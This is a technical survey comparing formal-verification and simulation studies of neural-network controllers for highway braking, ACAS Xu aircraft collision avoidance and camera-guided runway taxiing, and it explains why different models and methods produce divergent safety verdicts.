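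Prebet and colleagues blame the training environment. The Intelligent Driver Model rarely makes a front car brake hard, so the network had little chance to learn how to respond. The simulator also gave the controlled car full braking power every time, although the document allows for less. It seems to start trips from only a small part of the possible situations, which would explain how a network can pass 1,000 trips in default traffic while a verifier finds hundreds of crashes in the same traffic.

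The team tried to fix these problems with the second network. In each control cycle, a car had a 15% chance of beginning an emergency stop. Four fifths of the training trips started in situations that satisfied the stopping condition. The team also shrank the network to two layers of 16 neurons, because verification time grows exponentially with size. They assumed that the controlled car always brakes at exactly 5 metres per second squared. The second network had no crashes in 1,000 runs behind a braking car.

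NCubeV nevertheless returned 11,059 counterexample regions in 1.9 hours. Simulations from those regions produced 4,852 crashes in default traffic and 8,713 behind a braking car. These counts establish that both networks are unsafe in the model, but they aren't crash rates and don't show which network is worse. The second network had fewer regions than the first, but its analysis covered scenes with up to four cars ahead, and the number of regions depends partly on how the verifier divides up the space.

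The 1,000 crash-free runs are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true crash rate of up to about 0.3%, provided that future trips start in the same way as the test trips. A verifier's result does not depend on that assumption, because the verifier searches all the situations that the specification covers, including ones that the test generator would almost never produce. Neither the tests nor the verifier can show whether a car would meet those situations on a real road.

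### Euler crashes

The team replayed the second network's crashes with the car making an emergency stop instead of following the network. The car still crashed in 181 of the default-traffic cases and 40 of the cases with a braking front car, although the theorem guarantees that braking prevents a collision from any of these starting points.

The theorem assumes continuous motion, but highway-env moves cars in discrete steps using an Euler approximation, as the earlier braking model does, so a braking car travels slightly too far. The error grows with speed, so when a fast car brakes behind a slow one, the gap shrinks more in the simulator than it would on a road.

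Suppose the rear car is travelling at 20 metres per second and the front car at 10, they are 30.3 metres apart, and both start braking at 5 metres per second squared. The distances each needs to stop are:

| Calculation | Rear car (m) | Front car (m) | Gap needed (m) | Result at 30.3 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous motion | 40 | 10 | 30 | No crash |
| 10 steps per second | 41 | 10.5 | 30.5 | Crash |
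| 100 steps per second | 40.1 | 10.05 | 30.05 | No crash |

Prebet and colleagues call such cases Euler crashes. In the example they plot, the car crashes at 10 steps per second but not at 100. Almost all the crashes caused by the network itself remained at the finer resolution, so the finding that the network is unsafe still holds.

The theorem and the simulator gave different results here because they used different semantics. A simulator that replays a counterexample is also a model, with its own semantics. Repeating the replay with a smaller time step takes little effort and would catch this kind of false alarm.

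### What the Bergamo enforcer guarantees

Bombarda and colleagues, the Bergamo team, used the supplied agents and did not change the simulator's traffic. Their enforcer compares the distance to the car ahead with the RSS distance and commands "slower" if the gap is smaller. They made four versions. The most cautious brakes whenever the gap would be too small for a car at top speed behind a stationary one. The second uses the ordinary RSS distance, the third also speeds the car up when the road ahead is clear, and the fourth, for the three-lane road, adds a rule for moving to the right.

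They ran 50 trips of up to 100 simulated seconds for each combination of agent, enforcer and decision rate (one or two decisions per second), or 1,200 trips in all.

| Agent | Crashes without enforcer | Crashes with enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| Single-lane, ordinary | 0 of 100 | 0 of 300 |
| Single-lane, adversarial | 100 of 100 | 0 of 300 |
| Multi-lane, ordinary | 10 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Multi-lane, adversarial | 100 of 100 | 1 of 100 |

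In total, the agents crashed 210 times in 400 trips without the enforcer and once in 800 trips with it. That is a large effect, but 200 of the 210 crashes came from agents whose training rewarded crashing. The agents that someone might want to use crashed 10 times in 200 trips without the enforcer and never in 400 trips with it. All 10 of those crashes happened on the multi-lane road.

The ordinary single-lane agent never crashed, so the experiment can't show that the enforcer made it any safer. This agent also tends to slow to a halt when it detects no car ahead. Without the enforcer it covered about a kilometre in 100 seconds, an average of 35 km/h. With the most cautious enforcer it covered only 60 to 80 metres. The enforcer braked early, and the car ahead drove out of view. With no car to keep a distance from, the enforcer switched off, and the agent then stopped. A car stopped on a highway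 avoids a collision only if the traffic behind it stops too.

The single crash with the enforcer happened at one decision per second. The agent can see only the four closest cars ahead, and these may all be in other lanes. It first saw the nearest car in its own lane while overtaking another car, when it was too late to brake. The team ran 50 further trips at two decisions per second and saw no crash, though they acknowledge that rare failures may still occur.

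Before these tests, the team had verified the enforcer formally. Their first attempt, with properties written in temporal logic (a language for statements about what happens over time), failed because the model checker could not prove them. They then restated the properties as invariants, conditions that must hold at every step, and the proofs went through. For the third version of the enforcer, the invariants amount to this:

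```
gap ≤ RSS distance                    → next command is "slower"
gap > RSS distance × chosen factor    → next command is "faster"
gap in between                        → next command is the agent's own choice
```

These three lines describe only the commands that leave the enforcer, so a car could satisfy all of them and still hit the car in front. Proving "no collision" from the first line also requires showing that the command "slower" makes the car brake at the rate used in the RSS formula, and that braking at that rate is enough to avoid a collision. The RSS theorem proves the second claim, under its own assumptions. The first is about the simulated car, and the Karlsruhe team found it false for the supplied agents.

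Suppose the car is travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20 when the gap becomes too small. The enforcer commands "slower", which lowers the target only to 15, so the car accelerates for another second. The enforcer repeats the command, the target falls to 10, and the car begins to brake. The RSS distance allows for one cycle of acceleration before braking, but the car might already have used that cycle before the enforcer intervened. The braking is also unreliable, because the low-level controller sets the acceleration in proportion to the difference between the target and actual speeds, so the car brakes more gently as it approaches its target.

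The evidence that the enforced car is safe therefore comes from its 800 simulated trips, in which it crashed once, and not from the proof. The front cars on those trips behaved like the cars in the Karlsruhe experiments that hardly ever braked hard. A sensible next experiment would be to test the Bergamo enforcer behind cars that make emergency stops.

Bombarda and colleagues disclose most of their method's limits. They say the enforcer can't guarantee a safe state in every situation, and they list eleven assumptions, some of which they found by reading the simulator's code. The list doesn't include the behaviour of "slower". One assumption is that the safe distance can exceed the distance at which the agent sees other cars, even with an almost instant response. A car travelling at 40 metres per second and braking at 3 metres per second squared needs about 267 metres to stop, but it can see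 only 200. Another is that the enforcer treats the lane to the right as free if the agent would see no car ahead of it there, which ignores cars coming up from behind.

### Checking one step at a time, and other questions

The JAIST shield checks the agent's actions in order of preference. For each one, it searches a formal model of the current traffic for a sequence of events in which the time to collision falls below 2 seconds, and it approves the first action for which it finds none. It searches only as far ahead as the next cycle, when it will run again, so the search is short enough to run while the car is driving. Tran and colleagues chose the 2-second limit to match a Japanese safety standard and United Nations guidelines on collision warnings. In simulations on single-lane and three-lane roads, they found that the shield effectively prevented collisions with only minor losses in driving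 efficiency.

Such a short search can approve an action that makes a later crash unavoidable. In the earlier example of two cars 50 metres apart, the time to collision is still 4.5 seconds one second after the front car starts braking. A check that looks one second ahead would therefore let the rear car accelerate during that second, and the cars would collide even if the rear car braked fully from then on. The Karlsruhe rule would forbid the acceleration because it requires a gap of 65 metres to accelerate at this speed. In traffic where cars rarely brake hard, the difference between the two rules would seldom show.

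The target speeds also matter for this shield. To predict the next second, its formal model needs a rule for what "slower" does to the car. If that rule comes from the organisers' document, the shield will sometimes approve "slower" because the model predicts braking, when the car is about to accelerate.

Betancourt and Castiglioni asked how well a driver copes when its surroundings deviate from what it expects. One of their techniques, statistical model checking, estimates how likely a property is to hold from a sample of simulated runs, so it gives a degree of confidence rather than a proof covering every case. They applied it to a driver they had written themselves, so their result neither supports nor undermines the Karlsruhe verdict on networks, though they discussed how STARK could be used to validate learned agents. The same is true of the process-algebra paper's result, because a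 proof about the RSS strategy covers a network only if the network follows that strategy.

### How far the verdicts conflict

The Karlsruhe and Bergamo results come closest to disagreeing. The Bergamo team saw no crash in 100 trips by an unprotected single-lane agent, while the Karlsruhe team found both of its single-lane networks unsafe. But the networks were different, and their commands affected the car differently. The Bergamo team also sampled ordinary trips, whereas the Karlsruhe team searched for the worst case. Both results can be correct, so the verdicts are divergent. They fit together rather well, because the first Karlsruhe network also had a perfect record until someone looked beyond the default traffic.

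For the same reason, the case study can't show how often competent teams would reach opposite verdicts on one fixed question, and five papers at one conference would be a small sample anyway. The teams also weren't entirely independent, because they shared a document that recommended RSS, and at least three of the five papers use that formula or something close to it. If RSS had a flaw, it could affect all of those papers.

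The case does show how a mismatch between a document and a program can go unnoticed. Two teams studied the simulator closely enough to list its peculiarities, but only one list includes the target speeds. The Karlsruhe team had a particular reason to look, since its proof depended on what braking does to the car. The Bergamo proof stopped at the command, so it would have held whatever the command did to the car. Comparing the two models quickly reveals the discrepancy, because one contains an acceleration where the other contains only the word "slower".

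A mismatch between a model and a simulator doesn't show which one to correct. Prebet and colleagues treated their model as right and the simulator as wrong. In their closing discussion, they ask whether they were justified in changing the networks' actions or should have built an entirely different model in KeYmaera X. They defend their choice by citing the organisers' document, but add that such a document may not always exist.

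That defence seems good enough for the question they were asking, which was whether one can train and verify a network for the car in the document. It would not be enough for an audit of the supplied agents. Those agents drive by target speed, so a verdict on them needs a model in which the target speed is part of the car's state and "slower" lowers it. The Karlsruhe theorem would not carry over unchanged to such a model, because it relies on guaranteed braking, which the model would lack. None of the verdicts in the table above is an exhaustive verdict on a supplied agent as it actually drives.

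The simulator remains in use. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) trains agents in highway-env to drive fast and safely, and describes its other cars as following "simple and realistic behaviors". Prebet and colleagues concluded that highway-env as supplied is not a reliable basis for training safe car-control networks. These judgements could both be right. Most drivers rarely make an emergency stop, so traffic that almost never does so may be realistic on average, but a network trained in it gets very little practice with the emergency stops that make a following distance necessary.

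## Case report: aircraft collision-avoidance networks under different flight models

Several groups have analysed the same published neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, under different assumptions about how aircraft fly. This allows a closer comparison than the highway case, where no two teams verified the same network.

ACAS Xu tracks another aircraft, the intruder, and issues turn advisories for its own aircraft, the ownship. Once a second it issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. The original design looks up each advisory in a precomputed table of more than 2 gigabytes. That is too large for older aircraft electronics, so researchers trained neural networks to approximate the table in about 3 megabytes.

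The system uses 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values from 0 to 100 seconds). Each network has 300 neurons and takes five inputs: the distance to the intruder, its bearing, its relative heading and the speeds of the two aircraft. The network scores every advisory, and the system selects the one with the lowest score.

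In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) used these networks to test a new verifier and put their experiments online. The networks also suited other researchers because they perform a recognisable safety task but are small enough to analyse exhaustively. They soon became a standard benchmark, including in VNN-COMP.

The collision-avoidance networks are early prototypes, not the certified product. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) describes them as an alternative to the controller that an aviation standards group developed, which takes its advisories from tables. Papers on verification sometimes blur this distinction. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) describes ACAS Xu as networks and as due to be installed in over 30,000 passenger and cargo aircraft, but a verdict on the prototypes doesn't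 apply to any of those aircraft.

### Ten properties of single decisions

Katz and colleagues wrote ten open-loop properties, each about a single advisory, and checked them with Reluplex.

| Property | Requirement | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | Holds on 41 networks, 4 timeouts |
| 2 | Similar situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Holds on 1, fails on 35 |
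| 3 | Intruder directly ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | Holds on 42 |
| 4 | Intruder directly ahead, moving away more slowly than the ownship: never "clear of conflict" | Holds on 42 |
| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | Holds on 1 |
| 6 | Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | Holds on 1 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | Timeout on 1 |
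| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Fails on 1 |
| 9 | Intruder near after "weak right": "strong left" | Holds on 1 |
| 10 | Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | Holds on 1 |

The counterexample for property 8 confirmed a mismatch with the original table that had already shown up in simulations, and the team planned to retrain the network. Property 2 failed because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so after a turn, "clear of conflict" can score badly even if the intruder is far away. The team decided that this behaviour was acceptable, which means the property was stricter than the designers needed.

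Later papers have kept property 2 and usually count its violations as unsafe behaviour. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) estimated what share of the inputs covered by the property violate it. For one network the share was between 2.35% and 5.22%, with at least 99% confidence, and for four others the upper limit was also about 5% or less.

Marzari and colleagues also report that property 2 fails on 34 of the 45 networks, but Katz and colleagues had found 35 failures after testing only 36. Testing more networks can't reduce the number of failures, so if both teams used the same property, one of the counts is wrong. This looks like a small case of contradictory verdicts, and rounding is a likely cause. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* reports that a rounding bug made Reluplex return spurious counterexamples on two safe networks. *Reachability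 Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) also mentions an incorrect Reluplex result.

That would favour 34, but *UR4NNV* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) lists 35 failures for Marabou, a verifier that builds on Reluplex, and 34 failures and one unknown for Reluplex itself. Running the disputed network once on the reported counterexample would settle the matter.

Katz and colleagues proved properties 3 and 4 for 42 networks each, but Liang and colleagues list three networks that violate each property. Both results can be right, because the original properties excluded three networks. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) describes a later version that covers all 45. One of the networks that violate property 3 handles encounters in which the aircraft are 60 seconds from losing vertical separation, and one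 that violates property 4 handles encounters in which they are 100 seconds from losing it. It may be reasonable not to turn yet in such cases, even with an intruder straight ahead.

Researchers still cite these results as a success. For example, *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) cites them as a sign that the technique could verify real-world networks. The results support that claim, but because they are open-loop, they don't establish that the aircraft will avoid a collision. Julian and Kochenderfer had both worked on Reluplex, but they call the properties "only sanity checks" in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019).

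### Searching backward from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the original 45 networks in a closed loop. They define a collision as the aircraft coming within 500 feet (152 metres) of each other horizontally with no vertical separation, known in aviation as a near mid-air collision. An encounter starts with the intruder more than 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres) away. The ownship can fly at any constant speed from 100 to 1,200 feet per second, and the intruder at any constant speed up to 1,200.

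The other assumptions favour the system. The sensors are perfect, the ownship follows every advisory instantly and exactly, and the intruder flies in a straight line. By the one-direction rule, any collision that occurs under these assumptions is also possible in a model that allows sensor errors, slow responses or a turning intruder.

To keep the search finite, Bak and Tran quantized the system. Before each decision, it rounds the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid and then runs the unchanged network on the rounded values. The network now receives only a limited number of different inputs, so the analysts can run it on all of them and don't need to reason about its neurons. The search then works backward:

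1. Take a small set of collision states and assume which advisory the ownship was following during the last second.
2. Calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. The equations of motion are reversible, so this step is exact.
3. Run the networks on the rounded versions of these earlier states, and keep only the states in which a network would have issued the assumed advisory.
4. If a remaining state is more than 60,760 feet out, an encounter can start there and end in a collision. If no states remain, nothing leads to this set of collisions. Otherwise, go back another second.

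If all the collision states are unreachable, the quantized system is safe. If the search reaches a starting state, Bak and Tran replay the encounter with the original networks and no rounding. If the aircraft no longer collide, the counterexample was spurious for the original system, and the search restarts on a finer grid. They proved that this process eventually produces either a collision in the original system or a safety proof that covers only the quantized one.

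The analysis began with a coarse grid of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, which divides the collision states into about 1.27 million sets. The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the aircraft also collided in the replay with the original networks.

In one encounter, a slow ownship starts to turn as soon as a fast intruder comes into range but cannot get out of the way. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix this. They are more concerned about a case in which the intruder approaches from behind and the ownship is already moving clear of its path. The network turns the ownship back into the path, causing a collision that would not have happened without the system. In a third case, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the bearing to the intruder jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, which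 are the same direction but very different inputs to the network.

Many of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried restricting the ownship's speed. For speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, they proved the quantized system safe after checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. They found a collision in the original system at 964.1 feet per second, just below that range. The restriction is of little practical use because 1,000 feet per second is about 1,100 km/h, faster than an airliner normally cruises.

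The proof also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft that approach head-on at 1,000 feet per second each would cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in half a second, so they could pass through it between checks. This doesn't affect the collisions that Bak and Tran found, because those occur at the moments they checked.

The collisions are rare in random traffic. Bak and Tran simulated batches of 1.5 million encounters, choosing speeds and directions uniformly from the permitted ranges. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch averaged 17 collisions, or about one in 88,000 encounters. When they started at different altitudes, the average was 0.07. In 150 million same-altitude simulations, no collision involved an ownship flying faster than 452.3 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 881.6 feet per second.

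### New networks and tighter flight limits

Julian and Kochenderfer had reported a "safe" verdict three years earlier, but for different networks. They designed two simplified systems and trained new networks for them because some of the ACAS X systems, the family that includes ACAS Xu, were still under development and not public. HorizontalCAS advises turns, and VerticalCAS advises climbs and descents. HorizontalCAS has 40 networks with half as many neurons per layer as the originals, and it works at only one pair of speeds, 200 feet per second for the ownship and 185 for the intruder.

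The method works forward in time. It divides the possible situations into cells, 74.1 million of them for HorizontalCAS, and uses a verifier to list every advisory that a network could issue somewhere in each cell. It then treats each of those advisories as possible anywhere in the cell and works out which cells the aircraft could reach a second later. It repeats this last step until it reaches a collision or finds no new cells. The verifier alone took 227 hours of processor time.

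In the HorizontalCAS analysis, the two aircraft always stay at least 1,046 feet apart if the ownship turns at exactly the advised rate and the intruder flies straight. If their turn rates can deviate even slightly, the analysis reaches a collision. Julian and Kochenderfer then trained more cautious networks, which issue more alerts, and proved those networks safe for deviations of up to 0.2 degrees per second. They could not prove safety with position errors of up to 5%, or when the intruder was as fast as the ownship.

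VerticalCAS tolerates larger deviations. The intruder flies level, and the aircraft must be at least 100 feet apart vertically when they lose horizontal separation. The table shows how much vertical separation the method can guarantee at that moment as the ownship's acceleration varies more widely around its expected value.

| Permitted deviation (ft/s²) | Guaranteed separation (ft) | Proved safe? |
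|---|---|---|
| 0 | 390 | Yes |
| 2 | 215 | Yes |
| 4 | 113 | Yes |
| 5 | 101 | Yes |
| 6 | 12 | No |

Every row uses the same networks, so only the flight model changes the verdict. The last row is "unknown", although the published algorithm returns "Unsafe" in such cases. Julian and Kochenderfer acknowledge that when the method finds a collision reachable, the result may come from its approximations.

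Collisions also become reachable in the VerticalCAS analysis when the pilot can respond up to three seconds late. The ownship might climb past the intruder while the pilot is still following an old advisory, which makes the network reverse its advice. This can happen repeatedly. After adding a rule against multiple reversals, the team could prove the system safe again.

### A shorter sensor range

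Clavière and colleagues used the original networks, but only the five for aircraft at the same altitude. They fixed the ownship's speed at 700 feet per second and the intruder's at 600, and the intruder again flew straight. In their model the sensors first detect the intruder at 8,000 feet (2.4 kilometres), less than a seventh of the distance in Bak and Tran's model.

They divided the possible starting positions and headings into 198,764 cells and followed each one forward, subdividing a cell if the first attempt to prove it safe failed. After 12 days of computing, they had proved the system safe for 90.3% of the possible starting states. They could prove safety for only about 75% of the states in which the intruder approached from the front left or front right. The remaining 9.7% of all starting states are undecided because this method also approximates.

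No network could be safe for all of the undecided states, because at least some of them are unsafe due to the assumed sensor range. Suppose the intruder appears directly ahead and flies straight at the ownship. In this model the ownship flies straight for the first second, while the controller calculates its first advisory. Even if it then makes an uninterrupted strong turn, it has moved only about 490 feet sideways when the aircraft draw level, about 6.2 seconds after detection, which is inside the 500-foot limit. With detection at 60,760 feet, the same two aircraft would have had about 46 seconds.

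Clavière and colleagues modelled motion in continuous time and criticise Julian and Kochenderfer for checking separation only at separate instants. The criticism is fair in general but doesn't undermine the HorizontalCAS proof. The aircraft fly at 200 and 185 feet per second, so the distance between them can change by at most 385 feet in a second, and every moment is within half a second of a check. A separation of 1,046 feet at the checks therefore guarantees at least 853 feet in between.

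### Probabilities instead of yes or no

A model that lets pilots make mistakes will usually contain some sequence of mistakes, however unlikely, that ends in a collision. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) therefore calculates an upper limit on the probability of a collision. Its lead author, Sydney Katz, is a different person from Guy Katz, who led the work on Reluplex.

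The study used VerticalCAS networks, not the ACAS Xu prototypes. Unlike the networks that Julian and Kochenderfer verified, these have an extra input for the intruder's vertical speed. In the flight model, the intruder is equally likely to accelerate upwards, downwards or not at all. The ownship responds a second late, and after any advisory to change or limit its vertical speed, it has a 20% chance of accelerating in the wrong direction.

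For encounters that begin 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation, Sydney Katz and colleagues proved an upper bound of 0.0605 on the probability of a near mid-air collision from any starting state. The bound falls to 0.0473 if both aircraft begin in level flight, and the true probabilities may be lower than these bounds. When the team applied the same flight model to the table that the networks approximate, the estimates were only slightly lower, so much of the risk seems to come from the assumed behavior of the pilots and aircraft, and little from replacing the table with networks.

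Whether a figure of 0.0605 counts as safe depends on what level is acceptable. Clavière and colleagues cite, as an example, an aviation requirement that the probability of a catastrophic failure be less than one in a billion per flight hour. Comparing the two numbers would require knowing how often such encounters occur, because 0.0605 applies to an encounter that has already begun and the requirement applies to an hour of flying.

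### What accounts for the different answers

The studies of turn advisories combine different networks, speeds and sensor ranges:

| Study | Networks | Ownship speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | Sensor range (ft) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bak and Tran | Original | 100–1,200 | 0–1,200 | 60,760 | Collisions |
| Bak and Tran | Original, quantized | 1,000–1,200 | 0–1,200 | 60,760 | Safe |
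| Bak and Tran | Original, quantized | 200 | 185 | 60,760 | Safe |
| Julian and Kochenderfer | New | 200 | 185 | 50,000 | Safe with exact turn rates |
| Clavière and colleagues | Five of the originals | 700 | 600 | 8,000 | 90.3% of starts safe, the rest undecided |

Bak and Tran provide the best evidence about the effect of speed because they changed the permitted speeds while keeping the networks, motion rules and method the same. Over the full range of speeds, aircraft using the original networks can collide. At the two speeds that Julian and Kochenderfer used, the quantized system is safe, and the proof took about a minute. The "safe" verdict on HorizontalCAS therefore probably depends more on its fixed speeds, with the ownship slightly faster than the intruder, than on its new networks. Some doubt remains because the studies also differ in other ways, such as the rate of a strong turn,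 which is 3.5 degrees per second in the HorizontalCAS analysis and 3 in Bak and Tran's.

Both results concern the original networks, so the contrast between the ten properties and the collisions comes from what each analysis checked. A network can satisfy property 3 by ordering a turn whenever an intruder approaches from directly ahead, and still steer the ownship into an intruder approaching from behind.

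The flight model also matters, but most of the direct evidence comes from the newer networks. Julian and Kochenderfer turned a proof into an "unknown" by loosening the limits on acceleration, and they restored a proof for pilots who respond late by changing the advisory logic. These results show how sensitive such verdicts can be, but not how much change in the flight model the original networks would tolerate.

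These studies are also not fully independent, because Julian and Kochenderfer co-wrote both the Reluplex paper and the probabilistic study. Of the teams covered here, two outside ones analysed the original networks in a closed loop (Bak and Tran, and Clavière's group), and their results don't conflict. In Clavière's model, an encounter starts at 8,000 feet with no advisory in force. In Bak and Tran's, the networks have been issuing advisories since the intruder was 60,760 feet away, so the aircraft may never reach the same position. A direct comparison would require running the backward search at 700 and 600 feet per second with an 8,000-foot sensor range. That search could also show how many of the undecided starting states end in a collision.

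## Case report: a camera-guided taxiing network under different models of vision

The collision-avoidance networks take five numbers as input, so a verifier can search every combination within stated limits. A network that steers by camera takes an image as input, so its analysis also needs a model of the images the camera might produce, as the analysis of the braking car did.

TaxiNet is an experimental neural network from Boeing that helps keep an aircraft on the centreline of a runway or taxiway. A camera on the right wing photographs the ground ahead. The network uses each picture to estimate the cross-track error (the distance from the centreline in metres) and the heading error (the angle between the aircraft's heading and the centreline). A simple controller turns these estimates into a steering command, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes another picture.

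Two short equations describe how the aircraft moves, but no equation gives the image its camera will record from a given position. The image also depends on the sun, the clouds and the tyre marks on the runway. Research groups have modelled this missing step in different ways.

### Searching for failures in a flight simulator

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, used pictures from the flight simulator X-Plane. Their method, falsification, runs the system to search for counterexamples and doesn't try to prove safety. They varied the aircraft's starting position and heading, the clouds, the rain and the time of day, and simulated 30 seconds of taxiing each time. The aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centreline and had to come within 1.5 metres of it in the first 10 seconds, then stay within that distance.

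In more than 4,000 random runs, the aircraft met this requirement 55.2% of the time and left the runway entirely 9.1% of the time. The network did badly in the dim early morning and where a second runway crosses the first and obscures its markings. On clear afternoons its performance fluctuated as the aircraft's own shadow moved across the camera image. The fluctuations disappeared when the team switched off shadows in the simulator.

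The team then retrained the network on pictures from a wide range of conditions, including extra pictures from the hardest parts of the runway. With the new version, the aircraft met the requirement in 86% of runs and left the runway in 0.5%, but this version did worse on the easier parts than two other retrained versions.

These results cover only the conditions that the team sampled, and the simulator leaves out any visual effect that it can't draw.

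### A learned image generator

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, wanted a proof. (The lead author is Sydney Katz, who also led the probabilistic collision-avoidance study.) They used a much smaller network that takes a grey picture of 8 by 16 pixels, and replaced the camera as follows:

1. They collected 10,000 X-Plane pictures from a 200-metre stretch of one runway, starting about 300 metres along it.
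2. They trained a generator that takes the aircraft's position, its heading and two extra numbers, and draws a picture. The extra numbers stand for other variation, such as how much of a centreline dash is in view.
3. They connected the generator to the taxiing network. The combined network has 4 inputs instead of 128 pixels.
4. They divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells and traced which cells the aircraft could reach, much as Julian and Kochenderfer had done for collision avoidance.

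Cai and colleagues later used the same approach for the braking car.

The runway's edges are 10 metres from the centreline. Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position across its width if its initial heading error is reasonably small. In the undecided cells on the runway, the aircraft is near the edge and pointing outwards, where it probably has no room to turn. From any position on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, the aircraft reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

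The proof allows the two extra numbers to change at every step, so it covers long runs of misreadings if the generator can draw pictures that cause them. It does not cover other weather, other times of day or the rest of the runway. Katz and colleagues measured how closely the generator could reproduce real pictures, but they used its training pictures, so the check provides little evidence about new conditions.

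They also narrowed the range of the extra numbers from ±1 to ±0.8, because the generator produced flawed pictures near ±1. Under the one-direction rule, narrowing the range can only make safety easier to prove. They report that it did not significantly worsen the match with the training pictures. A benchmark based on this network, described in Ladner and colleagues' report on the 2026 verification contest, still uses the narrower range.

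The proof also does not cover deliberate tampering. *GUARDIAN* (2026) shows that, in a similar taxiing system that uses the same picture size and steering rule, small, carefully chosen changes to the pictures can steer the aircraft out of its safe region.

### The same runway without the generator

Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, kept the same runway, aircraft, taxiing speed, steering rule and 10-metre limit, but replaced the generator with pictures from the X-Plane simulator. The pictures covered about a million combinations of heading and position across and along the runway. They recorded the steering command for each picture, then calculated which starting points lead off the runway. The calculation isn't a proof, because it approximates what happens between grid points, but they replayed important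 failures in the simulator.

One failure begins 110 metres along the runway. In the morning, the network mistakes a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline and steers the aircraft off the edge. When Chakraborty and Bansal covered the marking with a runway-coloured patch, the aircraft stayed on. It also stayed on at night, when the marking was too dark to see. At 190 metres, near the left edge, the aircraft stayed on the runway in the morning but left it at night because the network couldn't see the centreline properly. Random simulation took an average of 145 runs to produce the side-marking failure once.

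This result is compatible with the proof by Katz and colleagues. The generator in the proof learned from pictures taken about 300 to 500 metres along the runway. If both groups measured from the same point, those pictures did not include the view from 110 metres. Chakraborty and Bansal also used a different network, which takes a colour picture of 360 by 200 pixels. Testing Katz and colleagues' small network on simulator pictures from the 110-metre point would show whether it makes the same mistake.

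A follow-up, *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024), also tested evening light and found that the aircraft's shadow had no significant effect. Fremont and colleagues had found that shadows were a major cause of failure, but they studied a differently trained network, so both findings can be right.

### Error rates instead of pictures

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, removed the pictures from the model altogether. They ran Boeing's 24-layer network on 11,108 pictures whose true positions and headings were known. They then divided position into five bands and heading into three, and counted how often the network confused one band with another. These are the rates for heading:

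| True heading | Read as left | Read as straight | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

At each step, the model randomly draws a position reading and a heading reading using these rates. The controller steers straight, left or right, and the aircraft moves to its next band. A program then calculates the probability that the aircraft ends up more than 8 metres from the centreline or turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

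The published model is small enough to follow by hand for two steps. The aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead. The probability that misreadings make it turn right is 26.6%, mainly because the network often reads "straight" as "left". That turn leaves the aircraft right of centre and pointing right, and another right turn would take it past 35 degrees. This happens almost only when the network reads the position as central (33.9%) and the heading as left (10.7%). Including the small contribution from other misreadings, the probability of the second turn is 3.7%. The chance of failing this way in two steps is therefore 0.266 × 0.037, or about 1%.

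That figure would be alarming for a real aircraft, but the model is coarse. Each heading band is about 23 degrees wide, and a single turn moves the aircraft into the next band.

The model also treats any misreading that never occurred in the test pictures as impossible. For example, none of the 398 pictures from the far-left band led to a reading on the right, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75% at the 95% confidence level. In the one case where Păsăreanu and colleagues could compare results with and without such misreadings, the difference was very small. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) uses confidence intervals to make estimates of error rates more cautious.

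### When misreadings come together

Multiplying 26.6% by 3.7% assumes that the second misreading is independent of the first, given the aircraft's position and heading. That assumption is doubtful because consecutive pictures are taken from almost the same place in almost the same light.

Suppose a network misreads 10% of pictures, and three misreadings in a row would take the aircraft off the runway. If the errors are independent, the probability of three in a row is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If the network instead misreads every picture on one day in ten, when the light is bad, and none on the other days, it still misreads 10% of pictures overall, but the probability of three in a row is 10%, a hundred times higher. The probability can't exceed 10% under any pattern of errors, because three misreadings can't occur together more often than any one of them occurs.

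The same reasoning applies to the two-step failure. Its probability could be anywhere from zero to 3.7%, the rate of the rarer error, depending on how the errors are related. The 1% figure is calculated as if the errors were independent, so it is not a safe upper limit.

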